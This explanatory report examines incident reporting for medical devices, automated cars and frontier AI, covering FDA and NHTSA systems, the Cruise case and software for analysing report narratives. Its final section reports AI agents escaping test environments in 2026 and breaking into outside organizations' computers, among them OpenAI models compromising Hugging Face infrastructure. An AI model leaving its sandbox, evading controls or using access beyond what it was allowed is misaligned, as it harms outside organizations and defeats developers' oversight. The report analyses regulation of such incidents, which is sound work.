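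The senators' letter led to the GAO's audit of December 2025. The audit covered recalls in general. The GAO found that the FDA oversaw 3,934 in five years, all started voluntarily by manufacturers. FDA officials told the auditors that they had too few staff to close recalls on schedule and that, for certain recalls, they could not make manufacturers follow their advice on how to carry them out. The health department accepted a recommendation to work out what staff it needs and was still considering whether to seek more legal power.

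### What the FDA has changed

The FDA has acknowledged many of these problems. In 2006 it admitted that it was receiving more device reports than it could consistently enter or review, as the GAO told Congress in 2009. In 2009 the FDA also promised the inspector general that a new computer system, due by the end of 2010, would document follow-up and make late and incomplete reports easier to spot, according to FDAnews' *CDRH Working on MDR Protocol in Response to OIG Evaluation*. A decade later, manufacturers were still filing hundreds of thousands of reports late and hundreds of thousands more with unusable date fields.

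Everhart's team proposes that the electronic form require the date the manufacturer learned of the event. The FDA could then automatically reject reports that omit this date, with no extra staff. The team also wants the FDA to send warning letters to companies that file late and publish a list of the worst offenders. The agency already has the powers and data to do both.

Recent reforms have mostly concerned what the public learns, and when. In November 2024 the FDA began issuing early alerts about potentially high-risk recalls of some types of devices, and announced an expansion in September 2025, 24x7 reports. AEMS adds faster publication and better search tools. Journalists and outside researchers, who exposed the hidden summaries and the Philips complaints, may find problems sooner as a result. But faster publication doesn't prevent late filing or give the FDA's analysts more time to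 read reports.

The FDA has also begun to build an active surveillance system for devices, which GAO's *Medical Devices* (2024) examines. Like Sentinel for drugs, it would draw on insurance claims and health records, so analysts would not have to wait for anyone to file a report. The system depends on knowing which device each patient received, but Everhart and his colleagues are still calling for device identifiers in those records.

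## Reports on AI already in use: medical devices and automated cars

Some of the devices in the FDA's database use AI, and since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has collected reports of crashes involving automated driving. The two systems give an early indication of how incident reporting works for AI, though each product does one narrow job. The car reports reveal more about the AI, mainly because a crash is easier to notice than a scan that software has misread.

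### Few reports about AI-enabled devices

Manufacturers report problems with AI-enabled devices under the same rules as for infusion pumps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study of 691 devices, found that the FDA had received reports of 489 adverse events involving only 36 of the devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

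This doesn't show that the 655 are safe. Before anyone can report an AI's mistake, someone must notice it and connect it to the harm. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists failure to make that connection among the reasons device events go unreported. For example, if a radiologist agrees with the software that a scan is clear and another doctor finds a tumour a year later, everyone involved may treat this as an ordinary missed diagnosis.

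Many reports on AI medical devices have little to do with AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined reports on about 950 devices. One home glucose monitor had 275 reports, 231 of them labeled "malfunction", but many described user error. In one case, the user got a false result from expired test strips. Counting such reports as AI failures would confuse user error with problems in the AI.

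The event label on the FDA's form, the main guide to severity apart from the narrative, doesn't show whether the AI contributed. Babic and colleagues considered it impractical to analyze narratives on a large scale without purpose-built software. That is true of the whole database, but one person could read 489 reports in about a week, at five minutes each. The harder problem is that reporters can describe only what they know, and few users can tell why an algorithm gave a particular answer.

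We also learn more from recalls about how people use these devices than about the algorithms. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices and found that the most common trigger for a recall was a "use-related deviation". Devices that lacked information from clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. The lack of studies may not be what leads to recalls, since companies that skip studies may also be careless in other ways, but the FDA could still use it to decide which devices to watch.

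### Errors that no single report can show

An AI device can become less accurate without breaking down. Suppose hospitals use software to check scans for cancer. Each month, 100 of the patients scanned have cancer, and the software detects 90 of them. The hospitals then replace their scanners, the new images look slightly different, and the software detects only 80. Ten more patients a month go undiagnosed, but each missed cancer looks just like the ones missed before. The software still runs and gives an answer, so nobody is likely to report a malfunction.

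Bias is hidden in the same way. If the software misses more cancers in women than in men, an analyst can discover this only by comparing its error rates in the two groups, which requires data on correct diagnoses as well as missed ones. Analysts often have no earlier figure for comparison either, because manufacturers had reported no bias assessment for 631 of the 691 devices in the 2025 study.

Adding a box for "bias" or "declining accuracy" to the form would therefore achieve little by itself. Hospitals would also have to routinely compare the software's answers with later diagnoses, much as the Vaccine Safety Datalink uses health records to find illnesses that nobody has linked to a vaccine.

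### Which crashes car companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order applies to 106 named companies and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A "Level 2" driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must pay attention the whole time.

A company must report a crash on a public road if it had one of the outcomes below and the system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The deadlines come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

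| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle has to be towed | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash | 15th of the next month | No report |

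The 30-second rule allows for the time it takes to hand control back to a human, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the system is driving. It also means that a company can't avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that its system switched off just before impact.

The reporting deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it disputes the account. The trigger for reporting is stricter than for medical devices, whose makers first decide whether the device may have contributed to the harm. A carmaker only has to establish that the system was on and that the crash had one of the listed outcomes.

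The rule in the last row of the table excludes some crashes that begin with a software error. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind dents its bumper, the company doesn't have to report the crash unless the damage exceeds $1,000 or the crash has one of the more serious outcomes. NHTSA wanted to filter out crashes in which someone else simply ran into a stationary car.

### The 2025 amendment

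Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day. They also had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor, and to file a monthly report even when they had nothing to disclose. If one company built a car, another wrote its software and a third operated it, all three might report the same crash.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why the agency relaxed these rules. To meet the one-day deadline, companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes confused its analysts. Now only one company has to report a crash, unless another has materially different information. This makes crashes easier to count, but NHTSA will less often have two independent accounts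 to compare.

NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates. It estimates that three quarters will take an analyst 15 minutes each and the rest two hours each, for a total of 6,582 hours. Three or four full-time analysts could do that work, far fewer than the FDA would need to read all its device reports, because NHTSA's definition of what to report is narrow. These figures are NHTSA's projections, not a record of the time its staff spend.

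The investigation of Avride, a company that tests automated cars in Texas, illustrates how crashes that injure almost no one can reveal a problem when they share the same few mistakes. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry after identifying 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit objects that partly blocked the lane, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Only one crash caused an injury, and it was minor. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to replace software that could change lanes without yielding.

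### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

A human driver caused the first part of the accident. The AI's failure was dragging the pedestrian, which Cruise left out of its report.

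The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video later that day. Its written report, also due that day, ended with the car's first stop, although the form asked for "post-crash details". The ten-day report, filed on October 11, also left out the dragging. Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report on November 3, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

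The consequences came from several directions:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence, and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Newsday reported.
- The California Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, according to SFist (2024).
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million.
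- In November 2024 it admitted to a criminal charge of submitting a false record to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years.

These fines come to about $2.1 million, which is little for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the licence probably hurt Cruise far more. The law allows fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. At that rate, leaving the first report uncorrected for 31 days and the second for 23 would cost about $1.5 million, so NHTSA's penalty may have been close to the maximum for the two reports.

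The case also shows how much an incident report depends on its narrative. The rest of the form could record that an automated car had hit a pedestrian, but not that it had then driven off with her underneath. Without the video, an analyst would have had good reason to blame the human driver and investigate no further. From the first day, NHTSA had evidence that contradicted Cruise's account, because it had received the recording as well as the company's summary of it. When Cruise later reviewed its older reports, it found another four that needed more detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

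### What the public can't see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but a company may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. A properly filed request keeps the information secret until the agency's chief counsel rules on it.

Tesla used all three exemptions for two fatal crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, a Model 3 with driver assistance on had stopped in a freeway lane, where other vehicles hit it and the driver died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the news site Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's redacted reports. The reports show that the cars were standing still with the system on, but not why they had stopped or whether both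 ran the same version of the system.

NHTSA can still investigate because it can read the full reports, but the redactions stop outsiders from checking its work. With medical devices, outsiders often found what the regulator had missed. Tesla doesn't redact everything. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 account in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care.

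### Missing mileage and uneven detection

The order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far they drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Avride said its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage, but readers can't check this claim using the public data.

Counts also depend on how well a company monitors its cars. Robotaxis record a crash in detail and send the data to their operator. Many privately owned cars with driver assistance can't do this, so the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it has better data. Companies have also confused driver assistance with automated driving in their reports. One crash can appear more than once, although NHTSA adds an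 identifier to help users match duplicates.

In 2026 NHTSA requested comments on the order. Some commenters asked the agency to add mileage, near misses or independent verification, but it declined all three. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early warning system that isn't meant for comparing companies, and argues that the additions would burden the companies. The agency can request mileage when it investigates.

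The argument that reporting is a burden is reasonable for near misses, since a robotaxi may brake hard many times a day for good reasons. It is weak for mileage, because robotaxi operators already know how far their cars drive. NHTSA itself made Cruise report its mileage by zip code every 90 days under the 2024 settlement.

### Failures that don't end in a crash

Some of the most worrying behaviour of automated cars involves no collision, so the order doesn't cover it. For example, the death of a patient in an ambulance blocked by a self-driving car would not appear in the crash data. *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder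 interference* (Popa, 2026) reported that cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, and that the agency gave companies until the end of the month to present solutions.

Similarly, NHTSA learned of alleged speeding by Tesla robotaxis in school zones from a petition with links to three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the case in October, lists no crashes. A system that accepts only crash reports would not have picked up the alleged speeding until a car had crashed, possibly into a child.

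Crash reports work well for finding mistakes that driving software repeats and that end in collisions, such as Avride's lane changes. They rarely show why the software made the mistake, so NHTSA has to request data from the company to find out. Medical device reports seldom reveal even a repeated mistake, because a wrong answer from diagnostic software can go unnoticed for months.

Neither system is well suited to products that change after sale. A carmaker can replace its software overnight. Each crash report includes the software version involved, but the order doesn't require the company to report when it installed that version or how far cars have driven with it, so a rise in crashes after an update is hard to interpret. Only after Cruise had concealed what its car did was it required, under a settlement, to report its mileage and material software updates.

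## Text mining and language models for report narratives

In Cruise's crash report, only the narrative could have revealed that the car dragged the pedestrian. Reporters can use a narrative to describe things the form's designers never thought of, but someone has to read it. NASA has two analysts read each report, but the FDA receives far too many to do the same.

Software can take over parts of this work:

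| Task | What the software does | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Moves urgent reports to the front of the queue | A report of a new hazard waits for months |
| Coding | Assigns terms from a fixed vocabulary, such as MedDRA | A search for the event misses the report |
| Extracting facts | Copies ages, drugs and dates from the narrative into fields | An analyst judges the case on wrong facts |
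| Finding duplicates | Links reports about the same event | One patient counts as several, or several as one |
| Grouping | Collects reports of similar events | A pattern stays hidden |
| Redaction | Removes names and other identifying details | A patient's identity becomes public, or useful details disappear |

### Four techniques and one narrative

Suppose a drug regulator receives this invented report:

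> I am 45 years old and look after my mother, who is 71. She started the new tablets on May 3. Two days later she couldn't find her words for about an hour. She didn't have a seizure. We stopped the tablets the next day and it hasn't happened since.

Keyword rules are the oldest technique. A search for "seizure" would flag this report even though there was no seizure, and a search for "aphasia", the medical term for losing one's words, would miss it. Ma (2025), in *Natural Language Processing in FDA Post-Marketing Activities*, describes a rule that FDA statisticians wrote to recover missing ages, which takes the first number followed by "years" or "years old". In this report, it would record 45, the reporter's age, as the patient's age.

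Such mistakes were uncommon, and the rule was 98.5% accurate on a test sample. Applied to reports from 2002 to 2018, it supplied ages for about a million of them and cut the share with no age from 37% to 27%. It also more than doubled the number of reports known to concern children under six. The reports still missing an age didn't mention one anywhere, so better software would not have helped.

Topic models find words that tend to occur in the same reports, without anyone defining categories first. *Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Models to Classify Phase of Flight* (2025) notes that earlier researchers used one called latent Dirichlet allocation on aviation reports. It might group the invented report with others about the nervous system, which helps an analyst explore a large collection. But this kind of model ignores word order, so it treats "didn't have a seizure" much like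 "had a seizure".

Transformers are neural networks that interpret each word in the context of the words around it. Developers train them on large amounts of general text, then fine-tune them on reports that people have labelled. A fine-tuned transformer can learn that "couldn't find her words" describes a speech problem and that "didn't have a seizure" rules out a seizure. But it can assign only the categories in its training data, even when a report describes a new kind of harm.

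Large language models are much larger transformers that follow written instructions and don't need labelled reports. A good one should answer, when asked for the main facts, that a 71-year-old woman had trouble speaking on May 5. But it might add that she had a "transient ischemic attack" (a brief loss of blood flow to the brain), a plausible diagnosis that nobody made. It might also record that she recovered when she stopped the tablets, although the episode was already over by then. That error would make the drug look more likely to be the cause.

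### Sorting aviation reports

Newer techniques don't always sort reports better. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could tell if the main problem in an ASRS report was with the aircraft itself. They used 89,194 reports, and the aircraft was the main problem in half of them. The software was trained on 80% of the reports and scored on the rest.

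The study measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged reports that belong in the category) with sensitivity (the share of reports in the category that the software flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

All the main methods scored close to 0.88 out of 1 on reporters' narratives, averaged over the two categories. A simple method that counts words, giving more weight to rare ones, slightly beat an older neural network that reads words in order. RoBERTa, a fine-tuned transformer, scored within 0.001 of that network. The scores were probably this close because mechanical faults have a distinctive vocabulary. The study didn't include a large language model, and the equal split made the task easier than finding a rare problem in the full database.

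Scores depended more on the input text. Some reports include a second person's account of the same event, and models trained on the main narratives scored 0.17 to 0.19 lower on these accounts. The drop almost disappeared when the second account was nearly as long as the first, so the main problem seems to be that short accounts leave things out.

Ihshaish and colleagues found a much larger effect in GE Aerospace's repair records for cockpit displays. Their software predicted which parts the workshop would replace. It scored 0.33 when given the customer's complaint, 0.78 with the technician's diagnosis and 0.91 with the description of the finished repair. Changing the model improved the score by at most 0.09. An agency that wants to sort reports as they arrive should test its software on the text available at that point, because testing on cases that an investigator has already written up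 could make poor software look excellent.

Scores are lower when a report can belong to several categories at once. In *NASP-T* (Al Machot and Al Machot, 2025), a basic transformer reached an F1 score of only 0.63, pooled over all categories, on ASRS reports from a 2007 text-mining competition. It also broke expected links between categories 323 times, for example by labelling a report as an engine failure but not as an emergency landing. Penalizing such combinations during training reduced these errors to 44 with little change in the F1 score.

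The method makes the labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. When a training report broke one of its rules, the method added a copy of the report with the "missing" label, whether or not the event had happened. Some crews continue to their destination after an engine fails, and a safety analyst would especially want to find those reports.

### Finding duplicates

Duplicates are rare overall but common in some of the collections that analysts study most closely. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* cites an estimate that 2.5% of VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 were duplicates, based on the half with enough information to check. The share was 11% for cases from published articles, where several companies may report the same case.

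Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, checked by hand 2,297 reports from 12 FDA safety reviews and found that 39% were duplicates. The share ranged from none to 94% across the reviews, and one event had produced 21 reports. The sample wasn't random, so these figures don't apply to the whole database, but they show how badly duplicates can inflate the evidence in a single investigation.

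Matching the coded fields will miss most of these duplicates. Only 16% of the duplicate sets agreed on all seven fields the study compared, including age, sex, drugs and outcome. The MedDRA terms agreed in 29% of the sets, partly because people code the same event differently.

The narratives were more useful for finding duplicates. Janiczak and colleagues used a transformer to turn each narrative into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. At one similarity cutoff, the software caught 96% of duplicate pairs and wrongly flagged 6% of randomly chosen unrelated pairs. Within a single safety review, where all the reports concern the same drug and event, it caught 92% of duplicate pairs but wrongly flagged 30% of the others. In a review of 100 reports with no duplicates, it would wrongly flag nearly 1,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

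The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses a program called vigiMatch to find duplicates in VigiBase, which held 44 million reports in January 2026. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version. The new version compares two reports at a time and adds points for matching details, with more points for rare ones. Two reports that name the same rarely used drug are more likely to be duplicates than two that name paracetamol. The program subtracts points for conflicting details and ignores missing ones. If the total passes a threshold, it treats the pair as duplicates.

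The new version also finds dates in the narratives and judges how rare a drug or event is in the country that sent the report. The centre's staff developed the program and also checked its results:

| | Old version, drugs | New version, drugs | New version, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real duplicates among 100 flagged pairs | 41 | 54 | 92 |
| Known duplicates found, across test sets | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

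A precision of 54% is reasonable given how rare duplicates are. The new version found fewer than three real duplicates in every billion random pairs of drug reports. But nearly half of the pairs it flags are not duplicates, so deleting flagged reports automatically would destroy real evidence.

In some countries, the old version flagged many separate reports as duplicates. In one African country it would have removed 5,679 of 19,042 reports (30%), and none of the 15 flagged pairs that a doctor checked were duplicates. It used worldwide averages to decide which details were rare, so it could treat a shared drug as strong evidence of duplication even when that drug was common in the country. Mass treatment campaigns, in which many similar patients get the same drug on the same day, made the problem worse. The new version would remove 286 reports there, and 6 of 15 checked pairs were real duplicates.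 An overall precision figure would not have revealed the scale of the losses in this one country.

### Matching reports to known AI incidents

Several news articles in the AI Incident Database often describe the same event, and editors link each new report to an incident by hand. For example, after a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, one headline mentioned 54 workers who needed treatment and another mentioned 24 who went to hospital.

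Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested software that ranks known incidents by their similarity to a new report. They used 3,805 reports about 815 incidents and kept 475 for the test. A small fine-tuned transformer put the correct incident among its top three suggestions for 98% of these reports, compared with 58% for a standard keyword search. The transformer's figure fell to 77% when it was given only the reports' titles.

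This would save editors a lot of searching, but every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. The test therefore couldn't show whether the software recognizes a new incident, which is what a regulator most needs to know. The software always ranks some known incident first, so an editor in a hurry could file the first report of a new failure under an old one. The test reports were also not all newer than the training reports, so the 98% may not hold for future reports, which may involve unfamiliar products and describe them in new words.

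### Invented and missing facts

Software that writes text can change a report's content, a risk beyond the misfiling that sorting software can cause. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, used a language model to turn 210 Japanese reports from the drug company GSK into English narratives. Drug safety experts judged only 73 of the narratives (35%) clinically accurate.

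| Error | Narratives affected (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Adverse event wrong or missing, or wrong outcome | 149 (71%) |
| Wrong date or time | 135 (64%) |
| Wrong drug name or drug information | 127 (60%) |
| Wrong dose | 34 (16%) |
| Mistake about stopping or restarting the drug | 13 (6%) |

These rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the model was small and current ones translate far better. Bilingual experts who checked the contractor's existing human translations of the same reports found that only 60% conveyed the original meaning well enough, and the model was trained on translations like these.

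Hakim and colleagues also built "guardrails", which automatically check what the model reads and writes. The strictest one looks up drug names in a dictionary and stops any report in which a name appears in only the original or only the translation. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name the model invented. It could miss a misspelled name if the correct spelling also appeared in the text.

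The same check works less well for symptoms, which people often describe in ordinary words. In the invented report about the 71-year-old woman, it would rightly reject "transient ischemic attack", but it would also reject "aphasia", a correct medical term for what her child described. It would also miss a false statement that she recovered because she stopped the tablets, since every term in it could be legitimate.

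Another check highlighted words for which the model had low confidence, but its confidence tended to be higher in the narratives that experts judged inaccurate. A reviewer who read only the highlighted passages would have tended to miss the inaccurate narratives.

Larger models can make subtler mistakes. *Confident but unsupported*, a 2026 study of drug-related liver injury, warns that a model may cite real records but overstate what they show, or treat a lack of evidence as reassuring, as when a report doesn't mention alcohol and the model concludes that the patient didn't drink. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 systematic review, considers narrow tasks with checkable answers, such as spotting labelling errors, more practical in the near term than leaving the whole safety assessment to a model. Anyone can check an extracted date against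 the narrative in seconds, but checking a judgment about causality means redoing much of the assessment.

### What AI does inside the FDA's new system

CIDRAP called the FDA's new database, AEMS, an "AI-driven platform", but the FDA itself names AI tools only for redaction and digitization, which usually means turning paper or scanned documents into searchable text. The agency also promises "enhanced analytics" and better case processing, without saying whether these use AI. It has not claimed that AI decides which drugs to investigate.

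Even these two tools need checking. AEMS publishes reports in real time, so a name the software fails to remove could become public before anyone notices. If the software misreads a dose in a scanned document, every later analysis will use the wrong number.

HHS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, an entry in the health department's list of AI projects, describes an FDA tool that extracts medical details from drug report narratives and uses them to find duplicates. The entry lists the tool's stage as "implementation and assessment". HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses* describes another FDA project, a language model still in development that would help reviewers search vaccine reports.

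The health department's plan to use a new AI tool to look for patterns in vaccine reports is more controversial. In Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool* (2026), the vaccine expert Paul Offit calls VAERS a "noisy system" because anyone can submit a report and there is no control group. Analyzing the reports with a language model can't fix either problem.

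### Rare reports and the cost of checking

Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether software will find a rare hazard. Suppose 10 of 10,000 reports describe a dangerous new fault. A program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate and misses all 10. A second program finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 200 others. It is only 98% accurate but much more useful, because a person can read the 208 flagged reports in about 17 hours, at five minutes each.

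The two reports the program missed are much harder to find. If staff read a random sample of 500 of the 9,792 reports it did not flag, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two. The missed reports are also likely to be unusual, because a new hazard may not resemble anything in the training data and the first people to notice it may not know what to call it.

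Careful checking takes a lot of labor. Hakim and colleagues had two experts review each translation and a third settle disagreements, so 210 reports required at least 420 reviews. The FDA's study of duplicates also had two reviewers assess each report, for a total of about 4,600 assessments. If one person spent five minutes checking each report in a 5% sample of the FDA's 6 million yearly reports, the work would take 25,000 hours a year, or 13 to 14 full-time staff.

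An agency can find more errors in the same review time by choosing which reports to check. Ihshaish and colleagues compared the software's answers from the pilot's narrative with its answers from the analyst's summary and found that they differed in 11% of cases. Starting with those cases uncovered more errors than starting with the ones where the software was least confident, whether staff checked 1% or 30% of the reports. ASRS analysts write the summary after reading the report, so this method can catch coding errors but can't help with the first triage.

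Adding human reviewers doesn't help much if the software sends them too many false alarms. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of duplicate detection at national drug regulators, where simple matching rules produced so many false matches that overwhelmed staff misclassified some of the real duplicates the rules had found.

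## What frontier AI developers must report, and the incidents of 2026

The FDA receives too many reports to read closely, while regulators of frontier AI receive too few. In 2026, AI agents, which can browse websites and run programs on their own, repeatedly left their test environments and broke into outside organizations' computers. Yet as of early December, there were no publicly known reports that a frontier AI law had clearly required. Most of the public information about these incidents comes from accounts that developers chose to publish.

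### What California requires

The main American law is the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| Kind of incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
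| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality | Harm from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must not come from a test designed to provoke it |

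A risk counts as catastrophic only if it also involves expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model that evades control. Only the fourth kind of incident resembles a near miss.

The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police instead of Cal OES.

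The law lists four things for a report to include: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The list leaves out the model's name and version, the cause, and any remedy, although a developer can put these in its statement. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. European airlines, by contrast, must analyze the hazard behind an occurrence and carry out a remedy.

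Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes an online portal where members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also send it confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could be useful, since the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during tests, but they cover potential harms rather than incidents that have occurred.

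Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

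New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). New York's legislators first tied reporting to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They then amended the act to adopt California's definition (Sidhu et al.). Illinois uses essentially the same definition.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". Frontier developers are mainly affected by the second set. They report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

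| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from early 2027) | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for the rest |
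| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |

The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A developer of a general-purpose model must also tell the AI Office what it is doing to fix the problem.

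These laws have not produced a common reporting form. Sidhu and colleagues consider the lack of standardized reporting requirements a significant gap and have drafted their own template.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). OpenAI disclosed the breach, published a technical report and allowed METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

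California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's wording suggests this is because there were no known deaths or injuries, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident, and no sign of damage on the scale of $1 billion.

The fourth kind comes closest, because the models did get past OpenAI's controls. But escaping from a test environment isn't necessarily deception. The exception for tests may not apply, since OpenAI had set out to measure hacking ability rather than to provoke its models into deceiving it. Someone would still have to decide whether the breach demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

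Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024. Newsom's advisers had recommended starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that this definition is too narrow, because regulators would want to know about an AI system that leaves a test and breaks into another company, even if it does little damage.

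In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Broader rules would also bind its competitors, so the request doesn't prove that OpenAI was acting against its own interests.

### Whether European law covered the breach

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the breach, but legal experts disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta argue that the breach may fall outside the definition of a serious incident, since it caused none of the four listed outcomes. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding. Herbosch argues that this breach was reportable and that future ones may not be.

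The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for more information after finding what they had volunteered insufficient. The requests also concerned a recent Anthropic model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews story. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

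Here the power to ask questions may have been more useful than the duty to report. But a regulator can ask about an incident only after learning of it, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had announced the breach itself. NHTSA relies on a similar combination of reports and questions when a crash report prompts it to request a company's data.

According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a second, later security incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The headline presents this as a failure to comply, but the article also acknowledges that the law doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

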